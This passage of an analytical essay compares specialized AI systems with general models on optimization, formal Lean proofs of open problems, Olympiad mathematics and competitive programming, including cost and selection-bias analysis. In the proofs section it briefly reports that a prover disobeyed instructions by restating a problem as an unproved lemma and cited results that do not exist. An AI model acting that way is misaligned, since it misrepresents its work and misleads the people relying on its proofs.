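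For small optimization problems, these tests support the generalist view. If a few thousand plain samples, or repeated edits to one program, come close to an elaborate system, most of the ability came from the base model. AgentDiscover also supports this view, because a general model took over the search rules, which had looked like the most specialized part of the scaffold. The Heilbronn results are an exception, and AlphaEvolve's hardest records might also be exceptions.

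The uncertainty inequality problem supports the specialist view. Writing a scoring program is a bigger job than it sounds because it includes deciding what kinds of answer the system may consider, and on this problem that decision mattered more than anything the systems did. It also includes closing loopholes, which several research groups had failed to do.

However, plain sampling needed the same human help. Once people had rewritten the problem, Gemini reached 0.3482 without evolutionary search. The human contribution therefore doesn't make a hybrid more specialized than a general model given the same task.

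Reformulating a problem can distort a measured crossing time. On a chart of the best bound by date, the drop from 0.3521 to 0.3482 would look like a sudden improvement in AI, although the models had not changed. A forecaster who uses such a series should check that the formulation stayed the same throughout.

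## Proofs of open problems: specialized provers against general models in a simple loop

Every task in those tests had a numerical score, so a search could keep any slight improvement. Proofs are harder to search for because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind built around Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, still applies evolutionary search to proofs. Its developers also compared it with simpler versions on open mathematical problems.

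### Four versions of one prover

Each version starts with a Lean file that states a theorem and has a placeholder for the proof. Lean compiles proofs with placeholders anywhere in them, so a prover can write an outline first and fill the gaps later.

The most basic version is a simple loop in which Gemini reasons, edits the file, gets Lean's error messages and edits again. If gaps remain when a session ends, Gemini records its findings in the file as a comment, and a new session continues from there. Many copies can run at once, without sharing information.

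A second version adds AlphaProof as a tool. Gemini can send it a gap and get back a proof, a disproof or a failure message.

A third version adds evolution instead. Its copies of Gemini share an archive of unfinished proofs, much as AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of programs. Lean can't rank two unfinished proofs, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares seven at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty. This version converts these comparisons into Elo ratings and mostly continues from highly rated proofs, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The full system uses both AlphaProof and evolution.

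One session on Erdős Problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof divide the work. The problem concerns sums of two whole numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. Gemini's answer was no, and it split the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained the real difficulty. Gemini broke that part into smaller statements about places where a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4, and AlphaProof proved them all.

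### Nine problems out of 353

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on all 353 Erdős problems stated in Lean in Formal Conjectures, an open collection, as of early February 2026. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had picked the 492 partly because they looked suitable for automatic proof.

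Two of the nine questions are parts of Problem 12, which had been open for 56 years, and the answer to one part implies the answer to the other. After the proofs came out, people noticed that a minor change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have settled both. A problem can evidently stay open for decades without being very hard, so its age is a poor measure of how skilled a human would have to be to prove it.

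In failed attempts, the full system often moved a problem's whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in other words, even when instructed not to. It also relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Lean accepts neither as a proof, and still treats the lemma as a gap.

### What happened when the developers removed parts

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran all four versions on the nine solved problems. They ran the two versions with evolution ten times per problem, with ten copies of Gemini in each run. They ran the other versions 100 times with a single copy and sorted the runs into groups of ten, so each group was about the size of one run of the full system. The table gives the share of runs or groups that found a proof.

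| Erdős problem | Simple loop | With AlphaProof | With evolution | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12 (ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 26, 741 (i), 741 (ii) and 846 | 100% | 100% | 90–100% | 90–100% |

The simple loop solved all nine and had a higher average success rate than the full system, 88% compared with 80%. Evolution without AlphaProof had the lowest rate, at 69%.

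The full system solved Problem 125 five times and the simple loop once, but if the two were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about 14% of the time. The simple loop's lead on Problem 152, eight successes to one, is much harder to attribute to luck, since it would appear by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

The full system compares somewhat better on cost. Its cost per proof was between a fifth and a half of the simpler versions' on Problems 125 and 138, but about twice theirs on the rest. These figures exclude AlphaProof's computing costs of about $60 per problem, which the developers say don't change the outcome beyond the margin of error.

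The cost figures also exclude failed runs, which matters a lot for Problem 125. The simple loop needs ten groups to get one proof there, while the full system needs two runs. If a failed attempt costs about as much as a successful one, the full system's true cost advantage on that problem would be about five times the published one. The same correction would count heavily against the full system on Problem 152.

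The base model mattered more than any of the additions. With Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simple loop solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts each. Gemini 3.0 Flash still solved none when it could call AlphaProof, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well without AlphaProof as with it.

AlphaProof alone also solved none, but it wasn't running at full strength. It used only tree search, with about 64 TPU-hours per problem. Its best Olympiad results came from training on variants of each problem for up to 500 TPU-days, which is nearly 200 times as much TPU time, although on a different generation of chip. The test shows that AlphaProof couldn't have replaced Gemini here at a similar price, but not what it could do with its Olympiad budget.

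### The full system chose the test

The comparison included the nine problems because the full system had already solved them. The simple loop could therefore match the number of problems the full system solved but not exceed it, and the test excluded any problem that only the simple loop could solve.

Problem 152 suggests that such problems exist. The full system solved it in the original search but in only one of the ten later runs, so the original success was probably lucky. If the full system succeeded 10% of the time and the simple loop 80% on ten open problems like this one, a single pass with the full system would solve about one. A comparison restricted to solved problems would include only that one and show a tie, even though the simple loop would have solved about eight of the ten.

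The simple loop's nine out of nine is more impressive because the selection of problems favored the full system. That selection also means nobody knows how many of the 353 problems the simple loop would have solved by itself. The developers had picked the full system for the large search because simpler loops did poorly on competition problems when they were planning it. They attribute the simple loop's later success partly to better language models and partly to Lean's feedback.

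The Erdős comparison also leaves out some of the full system's most impressive work. The system settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. In optimization theory, it proved a faster convergence rate for a known algorithm, which required finding the algorithm's step sizes and the proof together. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not report running the simple loop on either problem.

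### A gap that mostly comes from Lean

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection that supplied the Erdős statements, reports results that seem at first to support combining a general model with a specialist. On 100 statements with known answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 22.2%, AlphaProof 48.7% and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus 66.0%. The paper attributes the last result to combining Gemini's outlines and AlphaProof's search.

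But Gemini got its 22.2% in a single reply, without being able to run Lean. Other general models did much better once they could run it. Moalla and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same statements in h1, their simple loop for Lean.

| System | One reply, no Lean | Working with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 66% in h1 with a $25 limit, 73% with $150 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
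| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| Leanstral 1.5, a small model specialized for Lean | not tested | 38.0% |
| AlphaProof | not applicable | 48.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | not applicable | 66.0%, at up to $100 per problem |

With the same base model, the simple loop matched AlphaProof Nexus at a quarter of the spending limit. Nearly all of the increase from 22% to 66% therefore seems to come from letting Gemini check its work in Lean and try again.

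The benchmark is fairly easy. Only half of the 100 statements come from research, and most of the others are small checks that people wrote to test their definitions. Mathematicians had already proved the research statements, and the models may have seen those proofs in training. On a companion set of 100 open conjectures, the first modest-budget runs of Gemini, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none.

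AlphaProof may still be the cheapest way to prove easy statements, if one ignores the cost of training it, but a general model proves more for a few cents extra per statement. With a short search, AlphaProof proved 43.1% of the statements using about three minutes on one chip for each, which costs about 11 cents at the chip prices in the AlphaProof Nexus paper. With a search 16 times as long, it proved 48.7% at about $1.75 each. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, proved 50 of the 100 statements in h1 with an estimated limit of under 30 cents each.

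### The OEIS conjectures again, with newer models

Running a simple loop on a whole set of problems, including those the full system failed to solve, avoids the selection problem. Adamczewski (2026) of Epoch AI did this in *OEIS OPEN* with the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures. Each model could try to prove or disprove each conjecture, using a command line, a text editor and a $50 budget per conjecture, with the remaining amount displayed.

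Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures with a $200 limit.

More elaborate scaffolds brought no improvement. Adamczewski tried one with subagents, a to-do list and persistent memory, and another that let the models search 476,000 mathematics papers. Each tenfold increase in spending, however, added roughly ten percentage points.

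The comparison is uneven. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so some of the gap probably reflects newer models. The results were also checked differently. Google DeepMind's 44 had all passed a manual review, while Adamczewski did not check whether the formal statements matched the intended conjectures. When they don't match, a system can settle the formal statement without settling the conjecture. In its own runs on Formal Conjectures, h1 disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, which has been a theorem since 2003, because the formal version lacked a hypothesis.

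Each solved conjecture cost roughly $10 with Claude Opus 4.8, and AlphaProof Nexus's developers estimate $10 for their system. Claude's figure covers only successful attempts. If each of its 345 failures used the full $50, the cost per solved conjecture, including failures, would be about $127. There is no comparable total for AlphaProof Nexus, so the $10 figures don't show which system was cheaper to run on the whole set.

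Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and the catalogue lists no references for the sequences underlying 47%. Settling them shows that general models can do some new mathematics without guidance. It is weaker evidence of what they can do on problems that many good mathematicians have failed to solve.

### h1 and the same model on both sides

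h1 offers the fairest comparison with AlphaProof Nexus, because Moalla and colleagues used the same Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the same nine Erdős problems. h1 solved five of the six. On those five, a single long attempt did better than both the simple loop in AlphaProof Nexus and the full system.

| System | Average success rate on five problems | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
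| Simple loop in AlphaProof Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |

The missing problem is Problem 125, where Lean ran out of time on all sixteen of h1's attempts. Moalla and colleagues reasonably left it out because a cost per success is undefined without a success, but this removes the problem on which the full system did best. With Problem 125 included, h1's average success rate is about 69%, slightly below the full system's average of about 72%, though h1 is still much cheaper on the problems it can solve.

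The results against other specialized workflows were similar. Goedel-Architect plans a proof as a network of lemmas and gives each lemma to a separate agent. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the base model, it solved 597 of 672 university competition problems in four attempts, starting from proofs in ordinary language. With the same model, h1 solved 598 in one attempt, at an estimated $1.08 per problem compared with $1.47 for Goedel-Architect. MerLean, another specialized system, proved one more theorem than h1 on a set of 23 graduate-level theorems when both used Claude Opus 4.7, but it cost $118 per success, compared with $44 for h1.

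These systems mostly add planning and division of labor to a general model, without additional training. Their results are evidence about hand-written strategy, but they cannot show whether a model with AlphaProof's special training is still needed.

### Simple loops differ a lot

Moalla and colleagues found large differences between simple loops, so the scaffold does matter. On 100 competition problems with Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit, h1 solved 69 and an earlier simple loop, AxProverBase, solved 18. That gap is far bigger than any they found between h1 and a specialized workflow.

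Much of the difference came from practical details. AxProverBase has the model rewrite its whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 lets it make small edits to a file and see the result of each. In AxProverBase, 42% of failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, an error that h1 prevents by loading the whole library in advance. h1's score fell from 69 to 49 when the researchers removed its tools for searching the library and testing proof fragments. Restoring any single search tool recovered most of the loss.

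Persistence also mattered. On 100 hard algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Claude Code and 73 when it also had h1's instructions and Lean tools. It solved 83 in h1 itself, which makes the model try again whenever Lean rejects a proof. On the open Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including not to give up because a problem is open, did better than six attempts with a one-line prompt.

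Although none of this tells the model how to prove anything, it means that a model can score poorly in a simple loop because the loop is badly built. A developer who compares an elaborate system with a badly built loop will overstate how much the elaborate parts help.

### Is a simple loop with Lean a hybrid?

A system that combines a language model with Lean is a hybrid in the sense used here, because it includes an automatic checker. The comparison between AlphaProof Nexus and its simple loop is therefore between two hybrids. Marcus's objection to the Riemann proof, that it relied on Lean and its library, applies to the loop too.

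The objection is right about the dependence. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their successes were concentrated in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is mature.

Relying on Lean does not by itself make the loop a specialist system. The loop came from software engineering, where a compiler or a set of tests does the checking. General models can also find proofs without Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that an OpenAI model and a group working with GPT-5.4 both settled Erdős problems in ordinary language, but experts then had to check the arguments. Lean would have replaced the experts' checking in those cases, and the mathematical ideas would still have come from the model.

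Being a hybrid also no longer distinguishes a system much. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, the strongest mathematical systems, whether they write Lean or prose, are typically "agentic harnesses", meaning language models inside a scaffold. Hybrids differ more in how much work it would take to adapt them to a new subject. With h1, people would have to replace the search tools, the instructions and the connection to a checker, but they would not have to retrain the model, as they would with AlphaProof.

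The experiments with Gemini show that the ability to prove these theorems is in the base model, but they can't show whether the model acquired it through broad training or through extensive practice on Lean.

### What is left of the specialist advantage

On most of the problems compared so far, specialized parts now add little to a strong general model or make it more expensive. At the Olympiad, hybrid systems were about a year ahead of general models. On the Erdős problems they had almost no lead, because the paper that announced the full system's proofs also reported that the simple loop could find them.

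Problem 125 is the main exception. AlphaProof seems to have helped there, and the full system solved it more often than any of the simpler versions, but ten runs on one problem are weak evidence. Very large proofs may be another exception, because h1 works on a single file. According to Moalla and colleagues, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations used about 10,000 agents that exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. That coordination is much more complex than a simple loop, but it isn't specialized for mathematics.

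A lasting advantage from specialist parts would most likely appear on harder problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AIs the same scaffold and $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four solved none. Running that scaffold and a system like the full AlphaProof Nexus on all 68, with the same base model and budget, would test those parts on problems that neither side had picked.

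## Olympiad mathematics: the same human range crossed by a hybrid and by general models

Hundreds of people sit a new International Mathematical Olympiad paper every year, so we can compare an AI's score with a range of human scores. We can't do this with the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, because nobody has scored a group of human mathematicians on them. Both a hybrid system and general models have attempted the Olympiad.

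### What the scores measure

Contestants attempt six problems over two days. Each problem is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Medal thresholds vary with the difficulty of the problems. According to doc.surf's *International Mathematical Olympiad*, slightly fewer than half the contestants are supposed to get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. The thresholds below for 2024 and 2025 come from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, and those for 2026 from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

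| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 609 | 630 | 666 |
| Bronze from | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Silver from | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Gold from | 29 | 35 | 29 |
| Best AI score | 28 | 35 | 42 |

The average contestant scored about 16 points in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Most points come from complete solutions, so a single problem can greatly change a contestant's result. In 2026, three members of the British team each solved or nearly solved three problems and won bronze with 22 points. A teammate who solved one more problem scored 29 and won gold.

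Olympiad contestants represent only the upper part of the human range, since countries send their best students and most adults would probably score zero. The maximum score is 42, which seven people reached in 2026, so the scale can't measure how far an AI has gone beyond the best contestants.

### 2024: silver, with extra time

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned full marks on four problems and no points on the other two. Their total of 28 points was one short of gold, which 58 contestants won. That score would have won gold in 2021, when the threshold was 24, but the 2021 exam was much harder.

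The conditions were easier than the contestants' because people translated the problems by hand and the systems computed for up to three days. Google DeepMind says that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. This may be the one problem that the company says took minutes. If so, its account confirms only seven points within exam time, less than half of what a bronze medal required.

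The conditions were harder in one respect, because an unfinished Lean proof earns nothing, whereas a contestant can get a point or two for a useful step. One point on either combinatorics problem would have made the result a gold.

Google DeepMind also tested a Gemini-based system, which worked in ordinary language, on the same six problems. The company reported that the results "showed great promise" but gave no score.

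### 2025: gold in ordinary language

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 with general models, exactly the gold threshold. Twenty-six contestants did better.

OpenAI's model worked within the contestants' time limit, without tools or internet access. Former olympiad medallists graded its proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, which also reports criticism of how little the company disclosed about the model. Willison reports that the olympiad had invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version, but the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says the most impressive part of the result is the claim that the model was not built for the olympiad, though the evidence for this is OpenAI's own statement.

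The olympiad's own coordinators graded Gemini Deep Think. It also worked within the time limit and without tools, and it can follow several ideas in parallel before it answers, as The Decoder describes. Google DeepMind was more open about special preparation. It announced that it had trained this version on additional theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. Deep Think was therefore a general model with some special preparation. Neither company said how many parallel attempts its model made.

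Publicly available models were much weaker. *MathArena* (2025) reports that they all scored below 40% on the 2025 exam, which is under 17 points and short of a bronze medal. But Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a scaffold in which public models checked and revised their own proofs, and solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Those models were evidently already capable of winning gold, although they needed carefully written prompts to do it.

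A hybrid, Harmonic's Aristotle, also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model fine-tuned for proof search that uses tree search and a separate component for informal reasoning.

The 2025 exam may have made all these systems look better than they were. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* lists difficulty ratings of 15 for Problems 4 and 5, where the obvious approach works, and 50 for Problem 6, where the two companies' models didn't find the right answer. A system that could reliably solve moderately hard problems would have scored 35. AlphaProof's 28 points in 2024 included the problem that contestants found hardest that year, so it is not clear that the 2025 systems were better at the hardest problems.

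### 2026: perfect scores

That doubt lasted a year, until a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote solved all six problems in July 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that this was the first perfect score by an AI at the olympiad. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia the same week. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit by a deadline, and that RedNote said the rules strictly forbade human help.

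RedNote's model seems to be a generalist. *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a version from the same family that is meant for everyday jobs such as planning a wedding or a home renovation. The article takes the perfect score as proof of real ability, because the problems are secret and nobody can train for them in advance. Secrecy does rule out memorized answers, but a model can still train on decades of similar problems.

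Other developers tested their systems outside the official process. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four solutions to each problem, without tools or a scaffold, and a panel of three language models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. Because all the solutions were judged correct, the score doesn't depend on choosing the best attempts.

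Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* did depend on that. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran each model several times, kept the best score on every problem, and counted only the cost of the best run. A model that fully solves each problem half the time and otherwise scores zero would average 21 points in one sitting, a bronze in 2026. Taking the best of four attempts at each problem would raise its average to 39 points, a comfortable gold.

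Moalla and colleagues came closest to repeating AlphaProof's test. They connected GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, to Lean in a simple loop, and it proved all six of the 2026 problems in one run each. People at the company Axiom had written the formal statements, as people had for AlphaProof. Two years earlier, the hybrids had left both combinatorics problems unsolved.

### The bet on a gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky made forecasts about gold as well as about the hardest problem. In his 2022 post, Christiano put the chance at under 8% that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%.

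To count for the bet, an AI had to exist before the olympiad and work under roughly the conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge. The challenge required an open-source system that could read formal statements and produce Lean proofs within the contestants' time limit. The forecasts did not require a general system, so a hybrid could have qualified.

Yudkowsky won on the main point when two AIs reached gold level in 2025. Neither met the Grand Challenge's conditions, because neither was open source or wrote its proofs in Lean. But those conditions were about checking the result, and the olympiad's coordinators had checked Gemini's. The win is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view over the other forecaster's. Someone who had trusted them equally, and took Yudkowsky's forecast as 16% and the other as 8%, should then have favored Yudkowsky's view two to one.

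Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem held up better than it first appears. His rule, fixed in advance, counted Problem 6 as the hardest except in a few cases, such as when Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, so the rule picked Problem 3, even though fewer contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3. In 2025 the rule picked Problem 6, which neither company's model solved. By the letter of the forecast, then, the unlikely event didn't happen, although AlphaProof clearly did something close to what Christiano had doubted.

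### Three ways to calculate the crossing time

The end of this crossing is much easier to date than its start, because hardly anyone tested weak AI systems on whole olympiads. Two definitions of the start seem defensible.

The early milestone is the first success on a simplified olympiad problem. Hybrids reached it in February 2022, when OpenAI reported that a language model searching for proofs in Lean had solved two problems adapted from the olympiad. General models reached it in March 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 had solved a simplified version of a 2022 olympiad problem.

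A weak olympiad contestant solves one or two problems. AlphaGeometry was at about that level in January 2024, since it could solve roughly half of past geometry problems and most exams include one or two. General models had reached that level by spring 2025, when the best of them solved two of the six problems on the US olympiad. They may have reached it earlier without anyone measuring it.

The table uses three alternative end points for the human range: AlphaProof's 28 points, a gold medal and a perfect score. Its dates for hybrids are July 2024, July 2025 (Aristotle) and July 2026, respectively. The July 2026 date relies on an informal test in which the investor Deedy Das gave that year's problems to four AIs, including one from Axiom, and reported that all four scored 42. General models passed 28 points and reached gold in July 2025, and got a perfect score in July 2026. The pooled rows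 use the earlier date from the two kinds of system.

| Systems counted | Start | Years to 28 points | Years to gold | Years to 42 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids only | early (February 2022) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Hybrids only | late (January 2024) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| General models only | early (March 2023) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| General models only | late (spring 2025) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
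| Both pooled | early (February 2022) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Both pooled | late (January 2024) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Estimates of how long the crossing took range from about four months to more than four years. They depend more on the chosen start and end points than on how hybrids are classified. Using the late start instead of the early one shortens the crossing by about two years, as does ending a hybrid's crossing at 28 points instead of 42. Measuring general models instead of hybrids shortens it by about a year at most.

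Pooling hybrids and general models gives the same result as counting hybrids alone, because a hybrid reached the start of the range first and no general model reached a later milestone more than a few weeks before the hybrids. General models look faster only because they started later, so adding hybrids to their series lengthens the measured crossing time, as in the earlier invented example.

Mixing hybrid and general systems can produce a meaningless crossing time. Counting from spring 2025, when general models reached the level of a weak contestant, to AlphaProof's 28 points gives about minus nine months. The four-month figure has a milder version of this problem, since it starts with public models and ends with unreleased ones. Public models alone took about a year to go from below bronze in the summer of 2025 to a perfect score in the summer of 2026.

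All these periods are much shorter than the decades chess took, but they are measured from the level of talented students, while the chess period is measured from the level of beginners. Including Wu's method among the specialist systems might also move the starting date back by decades, at least in geometry.

### What the one-year gap can show

The usual summary is that general models caught up with hybrids in a year. The evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate, because the olympiad takes place only once a year. A general model that could have scored 28 points in late 2024 would have had no new exam on which to show it. The Gemini system that Google DeepMind tried on the 2024 problems might have come close to that score at the time. At gold level there was no gap, since Aristotle and the general models reached it in the same month.

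The gap also depends on the rules. Hybrids were the first to reach a medal-level score with unlimited time, but general models produced the first well-documented one under exam conditions, because nobody has published what AlphaProof would have scored with the exam's limit of four and a half hours a day.

Still, the gap shows that AlphaProof's special machinery was not necessary for long. A forecaster who took its silver medal as an early sign of what general models would do, rather than dismissing it as another chess program, would have been right within a year. This favors the generalist view as a way of predicting olympiad results, even though AlphaProof looks like a specialist. However, this is only one case, and several rich companies were trying hard to win the contest. General models might take much longer to catch up in a field with less prestige.

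The gap also doesn't show why general models caught up. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, writes that many recent advances came from general-purpose models without special mathematical training. That may be true of the olympiad results, but Deep Think had special preparation, and OpenAI has not published enough about its model's training for outsiders to tell whether it did too.

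## Competitive programming from AlphaCode to general reasoning models

Online programming contests cover a much wider range of human ability than the mathematics olympiad does. Codeforces, a popular contest website, holds them weekly and rates everyone who enters, from beginners to world champions. Developers have compared both hybrids and general models with its users, and OpenAI has tested both kinds on the same problems.

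In a typical contest, people have two or three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem describes a task in prose, with a few example inputs and their correct outputs. A server runs each submitted program on hidden tests to check that it is correct and fast enough. The hidden tests are a verifier, but contestants can use them only sparingly, because they lose points for wrong submissions.

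### Ratings and percentiles

Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess. If two contestants have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is about

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means finishing ahead in about 91% of contests.

AlphaCode's percentile among programmers depends heavily on the population used for comparison. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) estimated that DeepMind's system had a rating of 1238, higher than 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months. In an average contest, however, it finished ahead of only about 46% of entrants, probably because stronger programmers compete more often. Both populations exclude the many programmers who never enter contests.

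### AlphaCode: a million guesses and ten submissions

DeepMind trained AlphaCode's language model from scratch on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. It was therefore not a foundation model, although it could write programs for many purposes. For each contest problem, the system works in four steps:

1. The model writes up to a million or more programs, half in Python and half in C++. The prompts include random topic labels and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied.
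2. The system runs every program on the example tests, and about 99% fail.
3. A second model writes extra test inputs, and the system groups together the remaining programs that give the same outputs.
4. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten.

The third step doesn't require knowing the right outputs. Correct programs produce the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to differ from each other, so a large group of programs with matching outputs is more likely to be correct. On about a tenth of problems, though, no program passed even the example tests.

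AlphaCode solved 34.2% of a held-out problem set. Li and colleagues ranked it by simulating its entry in ten contests with over 5,000 entrants each, estimating how many points it would have lost for slow and wrong submissions. Their main estimate puts it in the top 54.3% on average, ranging from 48.4% under the most favorable assumptions about time to 77.2% under the least favorable.

AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023 and used fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro, a general model. The Decoder's *AlphaCode 2 is the hidden champion of Google's Gemini project* describes a similar process of mass sampling, filtering and clustering, with an added model that scores the programs in the largest clusters. On average, AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of contest entrants, compared with 46% of entrants for the first AlphaCode. In its two best contests, it beat 99.5%. Google DeepMind credited the improvement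 to Gemini, but the scoring model was also new.

### o1, o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares selection strategies that people design with those that models learn. Its results are directly relevant to what the specialized parts of a hybrid contribute, though it does not discuss reference classes. OpenAI estimated the models' ratings from simulated Codeforces contests.

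| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model that does not reason at length before answering | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early general reasoning model | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1, its successor | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi: o1 with further training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
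| o3, a later general reasoning model | 2724 | 99.8th |

The additions to o1 raised its rating by 541 points. Special training added 134 and the elaborate parts of the selection strategy added 122. Simply rejecting programs that failed the examples added 285, more than the other two combined.

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming equivalent of the mathematics olympiad. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for subtasks. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and grouped them by their outputs on 256 test inputs that the model had helped create. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties that OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads.

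| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, choosing at random | 50 | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi, using its selection strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, with no selection strategy | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, submitting the programs that took the most computing | 50 | 395.64 |

In the live olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213, which put it at the 49th percentile. The gold threshold was about 360. Like the human contestants, it was allowed 50 submissions per problem. The same system was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces, so olympiad contestants are much stronger as a group than Codeforces competitors.

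With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi would have won gold. Its model could evidently write enough good programs, but the system could not reliably identify them. It scored 206 points more with nearly unlimited submissions than with randomly chosen ones, and the hand-designed strategy for choosing submissions gained 57 of those points.

### Why o3's win is not a controlled comparison

The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the hand-designed strategy, because one company tested related models on the same olympiad problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. o3 even generated far fewer programs, about 1,000 per problem.

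But o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi. The version that attempted the olympiad was newer than the one OpenAI rated on Codeforces, had more recent training data, and was tested after the event. OpenAI didn't report a run of o3 with o1-ioi's strategy, which would be needed to separate the effects of training and strategy. The results suggest that the better model raised the score more than the strategy did. With simple ways of choosing submissions, going from o1-ioi to o3 added about 240 points, while the strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score.

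On Codeforces, o3 still depended on a selection step outside its own reasoning. It wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function chose up to ten to submit. The appendix allows a rough check of how much the scoring function helped. For 13 problems, between 1 and 14 of o3's programs were correct. Submitting ten random programs per problem would have solved fewer than one of the 13 on average, while the scoring function's choices solved seven. The rating of 2724 therefore measures o3 combined with a good selector, and a user who asked o3 once would get weaker results.

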